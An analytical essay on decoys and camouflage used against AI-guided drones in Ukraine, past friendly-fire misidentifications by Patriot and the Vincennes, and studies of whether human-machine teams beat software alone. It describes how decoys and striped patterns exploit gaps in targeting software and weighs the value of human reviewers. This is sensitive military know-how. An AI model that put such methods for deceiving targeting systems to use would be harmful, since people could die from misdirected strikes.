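Both armies in Ukraine use enough decoys that they would matter to any weapon choosing its own targets. More than half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are dummies, according to a BBC report cited in Focus' *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), a translation of an article by Peter Suciu. The M777 howitzer is a favourite to copy. Ukraine received about 150 real ones, and volunteers make plywood versions that soldiers can assemble in minutes. Some dummy tanks can move or give off heat.

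Russia buys inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers from China. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Telegraph, reports that some of the inflatable aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. The makers advertise models that imitate the heat and radio emissions of the originals, and hangars that give off heat as if they held equipment. The article cites no test of these sales claims.

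The same investigation found that Russia had imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of inflatable military equipment, about €111 million, according to *Rusia trimite tancuri gonflabile pe front*. At €500 each, that would buy more than 200,000 decoys. Either most of the decoys cost far more than the cheapest inflatable aircraft, or the customs code used for the estimate includes other goods.

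Some newer decoys seem designed to fool AI. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks along supply roads with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, imitating the crews that shoot at drones. The decoys are probably meant to fool Ukraine's Hornet drones, but UNN says there is no reliable data on whether they work.

Russian troops had already put mannequins in a wood in 2024 to draw ordinary FPV drones, according to УНІАН's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, so the tactic is not a new response to AI. Keir Giles, an analyst at Chatham House, thought the mannequins could make operators doubt whether they were attacking the right target. A decoy can therefore slow a supervised weapon without fooling the operator, because the operator needs longer to look. El Español likewise says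 that Russia's inflatable decoys are meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to check every target.

Striped "zebra" camouflage is a clearer case of exploiting a gap in the software's training. Radio Svoboda's *Камуфляж «зебри»* quotes the reasoning that a drone will be less effective if the pattern is missing from its database. The benefit should last only until the drone's developers collect enough pictures of striped lorries.

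LB.ua discussed decoys with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the AI guidance manufacturer The Fourth Law, in an October 2026 interview headlined with the question of whether anyone can really deceive AI guidance. The answer depends heavily on when the software takes over. NPR reports that The Fourth Law's module controls the last 500 metres of the flight. If a pilot has already marked a plywood howitzer, the software will steer the drone into it. In that case the decoy has fooled the pilot, and the hit is not evidence of whether software choosing alone would have done better.

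A person still chooses the target for most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, so the drones' record against decoys largely shows how well people recognise targets. Drones like the V2U, which search for targets on their own, are an exception.

### Can software see what people miss?

Unlike the sceptics, CSIS argues that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, because it does not tire and detects subtle distinctions that people miss. The advantage would be greatest late in a long shift, or when a target is only a few pixels wide.

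In the same report, CSIS calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing problems for automatic recognition and says they confound both algorithms and operators. The report gives no detection rates to settle the matter. Both statements could be true if the software handles familiar decoys well and new ones badly, which would explain why CSIS also says engineers have to keep retraining it. CSIS describes the systems then in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking.

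Better sensors can help either a person or a machine recognize decoys. Skydio, an American company, sells a reconnaissance drone with a camera that measures temperature, so an operator can judge whether a vehicle has recently run its engine. A plywood tank would look cold, but a heated one might not. Whether the camera can expose a heated decoy depends on how good the camera and the heater are, and removing the operator would not settle it.

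Russian sources disagree about whether software can find hidden vehicles. Life.ru's *Танк в кустах* quotes Dmitry Kuzyakin, a drone designer, who says that software trained on armoured vehicles may miss a tank once it has driven into a line of trees, while an operator sees the tracks it left and works out where it went. The Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika claims that Russian AI drones can find vehicles even under the treetops, according to Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку*. Neither source offers a test. Kuzyakin's example is convincing for software trained only on vehicles, because tracks in the mud are evidence of a tank but look nothing like one. Engineers could also train software to look for tracks, but the enemy could then lay false ones.

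People can spot decoys. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* (2026) describes Russian operators who pick out two real targets on a screen full of heat traps, fake transmitters and plywood decoys. But Rossiyskaya Gazeta is a state newspaper praising its own side's soldiers, so it would be less likely to report their failures.

On 26 January 2026, a drone from Russia's elite Rubicon unit hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an airfield about 200 km behind the front. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that some Russians celebrated until they looked at the drone's video. The air intake was the wrong shape and the wings sagged, and Rubicon admitted that the aircraft was a dummy. Someone with time to compare the video with a photograph of a real F-16 could have spotted the dummy and saved the drone, which suggests that the problem was the hurry of the attack more than human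 eyesight.

A human reviewer may be no better than software at recognising decoy drones. Of the 810 drones that Russia launched on 7 September 2025, half were imitations that Ukraine's air defences could not tell from armed Shaheds, according to Focus. A reviewer who sees the same radar track as the software can only guess, and letting a drone through is dangerous when half are armed. Ukraine also uses decoys to make Russian air defences fire, so that armed drones can fly past while the crews reload, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* (2025). Decoys would deceive an automatic mode as easily as a person, and it would run out of missiles sooner.

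Deception is also harder to discover when the weapon has no link to its operator. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* describes a drone with no antenna in the Zaporizhzhia strike. Such a drone sends back no picture of what it hit, whereas Rubicon had video. The drone's owner may not find out if half of its targets were rubber decoys, and developers get no examples with which to retrain the software.

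### Patriot's errors and the Vincennes

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait without any enemy deception. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Its speed and descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the system labelled it as one. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no answer. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

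The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of just the ones Iraq might have. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had better information.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptors destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Earlier, a Patriot radar had locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar with a missile.

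People supervised Patriot in all these cases, but their supervision had little chance of working. The battery's crew approved the shot at the Tornado because of the system's own label. In the second case, the person giving the order did not know it would cause a launch. A reviewer needs a separate source of information, such as a camera image or a flight plan, to catch the software's errors.

The incidents also show that an error rate that sounds tiny can still be deadly when nearly everything on the screen is friendly. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Iraq fired only a small number of missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even one mistake per million observations could kill people.

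Human crews can also misidentify targets. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending when it was climbing. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people on board died.

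On the Vincennes, the Aegis system had the right data, but the crew misread it under stress. A system that fired only on its own measurements might not have shot down the airliner, though that depends on the rules its designers gave it, since a climbing aircraft can also be hostile. The Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot case support opposite conclusions, and two cases can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes. They do show that human approval can fail whether or not the system has labeled the target correctly.

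### How much a reviewer is worth against decoys

The value of a reviewer can still be calculated for assumed error rates. In an invented example, an area holds 10 real targets and 40 decoys. The software attacks 90 per cent of the real targets and 20 per cent of the decoys, so it attacks 9 real targets and wastes 8 weapons on decoys. Of its 17 attacks, 53 per cent are on real targets.

A person then reviews every attack the software proposes. The reviewer rejects three quarters of the decoys, which leaves 2, but also rejects a tenth of the real targets by mistake, which leaves 8.1. Of the 10.1 remaining attacks, 8.1, or 80 per cent, are aimed at real targets.

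Supervision also loses some approved attacks, because the target disappears or jamming intervenes. If L is the share lost in this way, and each loss uses up a weapon, the two arrangements hit equally often per weapon launched when

(1 − L) × 8.1 / 10.1 = 9 / 17

This gives L = 34 per cent. If delay loses a smaller share of targets than that, the supervised force gets more from each weapon. A ten-second delay loses fewer than 2 per cent of targets exposed for an average of ten minutes, so the supervised force does better against them. The same delay loses 39 per cent of targets exposed for an average of twenty seconds, and there the software does slightly better alone.

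The number of decoys changes the answer a great deal:

| Decoys among 10 real targets | Well-aimed attacks, software alone | Well-aimed attacks, with a reviewer | Approved attacks that supervision can afford to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 82% | 94% | 13% |
| 40 | 53% | 80% | 34% |
| 100 | 31% | 62% | 50% |

With no decoys, the reviewer can only make the result worse. The BBC's figure of more than half suggests that for some weapons in Ukraine the second row is closer to the truth than the third. Better software has the same effect as fewer decoys. If it attacked 5 per cent of decoys instead of 20, an area with 40 decoys would give the same result as one with 10 does now. The enemy could cancel that improvement by putting out four times as many decoys.

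### When wasting weapons is cheap

Hits per weapon is the right measure for an army short of weapons. An army with plenty of cheap drones may care more about how many targets it destroys. In the example, the software alone destroys 9 targets, while the supervised force destroys at most 8.1. The software uses 6.9 more weapons to destroy 0.9 more targets, or about 7.7 extra weapons for each extra target.

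If a lorry and its load are worth $50,000, attacking everything without review makes sense for any weapon that costs less than about $6,500. An FPV drone with simple guidance costs $650, far below that limit, so the army would do better to attack everything and accept the waste. A Hornet, at about €5,000, is close to the limit. For a missile costing $100,000, a human reviewer is clearly worth having.

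The reviewer also saves a drone by rejecting its target only if the drone can then return or look for another target. If every rejected drone ran out of battery and crashed, the supervised force would use up all 17 drones for 8.1 hits. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, which is lower than the software's 53 per cent even if the review caused no delay.

The assumption may overstate the reviewer's skill, because the 8 decoys that reach the reviewer have already fooled the software and are probably the most lifelike of the 40. If they fooled the person every time, and the person still rejected a tenth of the real targets, only 50 per cent of attacks would be aimed at real targets. Supervision works best against decoys designed to fool software, such as odd patterns, and worst against decoys that also look real to people, such as a good inflatable jet.

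Attacking a decoy only wastes a weapon, but the Patriot batteries hit their own side's aircraft, and errors like that can reverse the result for cheap drones. Suppose that some of the 8 wrong attacks in the example would hit friendly vehicles, each worth as much as an enemy target, and that the reviewer stops three quarters of these attacks too. Two such vehicles are enough to put the supervised force ahead, even if the drones cost nothing. The software's 9 hits are then worth 7 after subtracting its own side's losses, while the supervised force's 8.1 hits are worth 7.6. The supervised force stays ahead as long as it loses less than about 8 per cent of its approved attacks to delay or jamming.

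## Do humans and machines together fight better than machines alone?

The calculations about decoys assumed a reviewer who catches three quarters of the software's mistakes. Many military thinkers expect people to contribute more than that, so that humans and machines together beat machines alone. Supervision would then be an advantage in combat. Researchers have tested a civilian version of this claim in more than a hundred experiments, and on average the teams did worse than the better of the human or the machine working alone.

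### The case for centaurs

In a 2016 article, "Centaur Warfighting", Paul Scharre compared weapons that combine people and machines to the centaur, which is half human and half horse. He argued that these will be the best weapons because machines are precise and reliable, while people cope better with the unexpected. A person can help to operate the weapon, step in when it fails, and take moral responsibility for the attack. Only the first two of these jobs can help win a fight. Scharre accepted that a person adds little when a weapon has to react faster than people can, or has lost its communications link. The Pentagon had adopted the same image for its "third offset" strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals through technology, as Macak and Jensen (2017) describe in *Your Grandfather’s Manned-Unmanned Teaming*.

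Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech draw on economics to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, according to Georgia Tech. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgment become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

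For a weapon, suppose software puts the probability that a vehicle is an enemy launcher at p. Attacking makes sense if

p × (gain from a hit) > (1 − p) × (cost of a mistake)

If a mistake does as much harm as a hit does good, the weapon should attack whenever p, the probability that the target is valid, is above 50 per cent. If the harm is ten times the good, p has to be above about 91 per cent. Better software estimates p more accurately but doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be.

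Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that armies using AI will become more complex, and that enemies will attack their data and judgment, according to the abstract in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). They expect uncertainty and friction instead of rapid robotic wars. In the subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgment both a strength and a "strategic liability".

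These predictions could all come true even if supervised weapons don't beat autonomous ones. A commander can supply the judgment by setting the 91 per cent threshold before launch. Someone watching the weapon adds more only if how bad a mistake would be changes during the mission, or depends on something nobody thought to write down. For example, the army may have decided an hour ago that it needs the bridge the target is standing on.

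Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, make the boldest prediction, that human-machine teams will outmanoeuvre and out-think forces that consist only of AI. They base these teams on the mahout, who drove an elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. In the modern version, soldiers would supervise the weapons, while separate AI operators would monitor the software and replace any model that was failing. They expect battlefield AI to meet surprises like the one at Megara in 266 BC, when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which fled. The besiegers afterwards housed their elephants with pigs so that the elephants would get used to them. Feldman and colleagues also warn that an enemy who can fool one weapon can fool every other weapon running the same model.

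Part of the remedy doesn't need a person in the fight. If an army loads one model on 50 drones and a different one on another 50, a paint scheme that defeats the first model leaves half the drones working. Developers can replace the failed model before the next raid. Live operators help only if they notice the failure during the raid and can still communicate with the drones. When jamming cuts the link, Feldman and colleagues would hand control to software trained to imitate the operators, which leaves nobody supervising the weapon. Their evidence consists of historical analogies, with no experiments.

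### What happened in chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of working with the programs. At that time, a good team of people and computers could beat a strong program playing alone.

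That advantage has since faded because chess programs improved. A person who overrules one of the best programs now usually picks a worse move. Feldman and colleagues cite advanced chess as support for human-machine teams, but its later history suggests that people helped only while the programs still made mistakes a person could see.

People may remain useful for longer in war than in chess. Software on a battlefield has incomplete information and faces an enemy looking for new ways to mislead it, while a chess program sees the whole board, plays by fixed rules and can't be deceived about which piece is which. However, the 2005 players could spend minutes on a difficult move, and people in combat may not have that long.

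### Teams against their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the first large review of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review, which MIT Sloan reports appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses differences as g, where 1 means that two averages differ by one standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores.

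Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger:

| Results included | Team compared with the better partner alone |
| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19, which could be chance |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
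| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Approving an attack is a decision between fixed options, the kind of task in which teams did worse. In the experiments, adding a person made the result worse when the AI was the stronger partner (A − S was positive). When the person was stronger, the team did better than either alone (A − S was negative).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They compare two tasks from one study, which had the same design and equally accurate AI:

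| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's when exactly one of them was right. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, the bird teams chose correctly in about 86 per cent of these cases and the hotel teams in about 60 per cent. The hotel teams would have been right in 69 per cent if they had always trusted the AI. A supervisor who can barely do the task alone is therefore a poor judge of when the software has failed.

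In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) review 420 papers on generative AI, a newer kind of AI that produces text or images. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and reading, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the results agree with those of the earlier review, even though the two reviews share almost no studies.

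In experiments, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of the experiments may explain that correlation. An operator who approves every attack repeats recognition work the software has already done. The two would divide the work if the software handled the obvious tanks and passed only the doubtful shapes to the operator.

None of this evidence comes from combat. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and nobody was jamming them or setting out decoys. Most studies of people working with autonomous systems have taken place in laboratories, according to a review of 76 studies cited in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The results also varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular weapon.

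### Cadets and bad advice

Two experiments came closer to a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, seeing each for 7 or 10 seconds. Most then received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

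The results suggest that moderate knowledge of AI makes people most likely to defer to it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

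Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier aircraft, where an attentive person could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. This is encouraging for supervision, since the cadets resisted most of the bad advice.

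The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. That figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust, because it seems to include many who kept an answer that was already right and that the AI agreed with. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the figure would otherwise mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions.

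The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still being tested. The young civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Training may therefore help operators match their trust to a system's record. But the cadets had also had more exposure to AI than the civilians, whose survey took place three years earlier.

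The participants probably did better because they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A drone operator often sees the software's box around a target before making a judgment, which may make the software's choice harder to question. An army could copy the experiment's order by hiding the box for the first two seconds. The experiment also can't show whether a cadet with AI would beat AI alone, because the researchers set how often the advice was wrong.

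### AI planners in Las Vegas

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (January 2026) describes a US Air Force trial in September 2025. AI tools from six companies and military personnel from the US, Canada and Britain solved the same problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes, and the best tool was up to 90 per cent faster. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of that tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

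The gap is large, but the trial gave the best tool several advantages. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, said the organisers deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot the material under pressure, while the winning company had converted all of it into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of six tools rather than a typical one. Ohlund said none of the six was ready for operational use, and that producing options is one of 13 steps in making a plan.

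The published results don't include a score for people working with the tools. One lieutenant said that the AI had given the staff "a solid starting point to build from", which is a reason to expect teams to beat people alone. It is much less certain that teams would beat the best tool. With 3 bad plans in every 100, a reviewer who rejected all 3 along with 5 good ones would make the results worse, unless a bad plan did considerably more harm than the loss of a good one.

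Kahn and colleagues report a similar gain in targeting. Twenty people using the US military's Maven software performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. This is strong evidence that software makes staff more productive. But neither comparison concerned permission to fire, and the Maven comparison didn't test the software without the twenty people.

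Advocates of human-machine teaming have themselves called for more trials. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), which relies largely on workshops and interviews, warns that armies that neglect teaming risk losing their advantage. It recommends repeated experiments in which people learn where their machines fail.

### Machines in charge of people

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, agree that people and machines will fight together, but expect the machines to be in charge, like the bull's head on a minotaur's human body. According to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, they reason that AI is better at the thinking that war requires than robots are at replacing soldiers' bodies. They conclude that an army should let AI direct and people carry out its orders, and that such teams would probably beat teams of robots under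 human control.

The Air Force trial gives some support to the first half of that reasoning, at least for planning. The second half is already more doubtful, because Ukrainian ground robots have held positions for weeks while their operators were elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested a minotaur force against a centaur force.

If they are right, people could lose command and still decide whether to shoot. When software sends a soldier to a building, the soldier can see who is standing in the doorway and hold fire. That soldier may catch a mistake better than an operator looking at a compressed picture, because the soldier has a view of the scene that the software lacks.

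### When a supervisor adds fighting value

A supervisor helps in combat when the harm they prevent by stopping wrong attacks outweighs the benefit they lose by delaying or refusing right ones. In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a wrong attack does as much harm as a right one does good. A reviewer with a separate camera view stops three quarters of the wrong attacks and loses 7 per cent of the right ones through delay and mistaken refusals. The variations in the table are also invented.

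| Reviewer | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate view, checks everything | 7.5 | 6.3 | +1.2 |
| Sees only what the software sees, so stops a quarter of the wrong attacks | 2.5 | 6.3 | −3.8 |
| Separate view, but brief exposures mean that 40% of right attacks are lost | 7.5 | 36 | −28.5 |
| Separate view, checks only vehicles under trees | 6.0 | 0.8 | +5.2 |

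The second row shows why a supervisor needs independent information, such as the view from a second camera, a flight plan or news that a friendly patrol has moved. Someone who looks at the same blurred image as the software will often make the same mistake.

In the last row, the army knows from testing that its software makes most of its mistakes under trees. Twenty of the 100 proposals are vehicles under trees, and they include 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The reviewer checks only those 20, and stops 6 wrong attacks and about one right one. The other 80 go ahead under a pre-authorisation for vehicles in the open. Checking only where the software is known to err works better here than checking every proposal, and it is a fifth of the work.

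Operators have to know which of the software's proposals to doubt, so a general warning that AI can be wrong would not be enough. That knowledge goes out of date when the enemy changes its camouflage or the developers change the software, so an army would have to keep testing its weapons against known objects and telling operators the results. Confidence scores and explanations from the software may not give operators this knowledge, since neither made a significant difference to how teams performed in the 2024 review.

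Human intervention can make the result worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them not to touch the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot has little time to act and no better information than the computer. Kahn argues that simply placing a person in the loop creates a false sense of security.

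The table counts only gains and losses in the fight. An army that mistakenly attacks a bus may lose only a drone, just as it would if it attacked a decoy, but people have died, and the law of war and most people's morality treat the two mistakes very differently. A reviewer can therefore be worth having despite being a handicap in combat. A state could reasonably accept the net loss of 3.8 in the second row if the attacks its reviewers stopped would have killed civilians.
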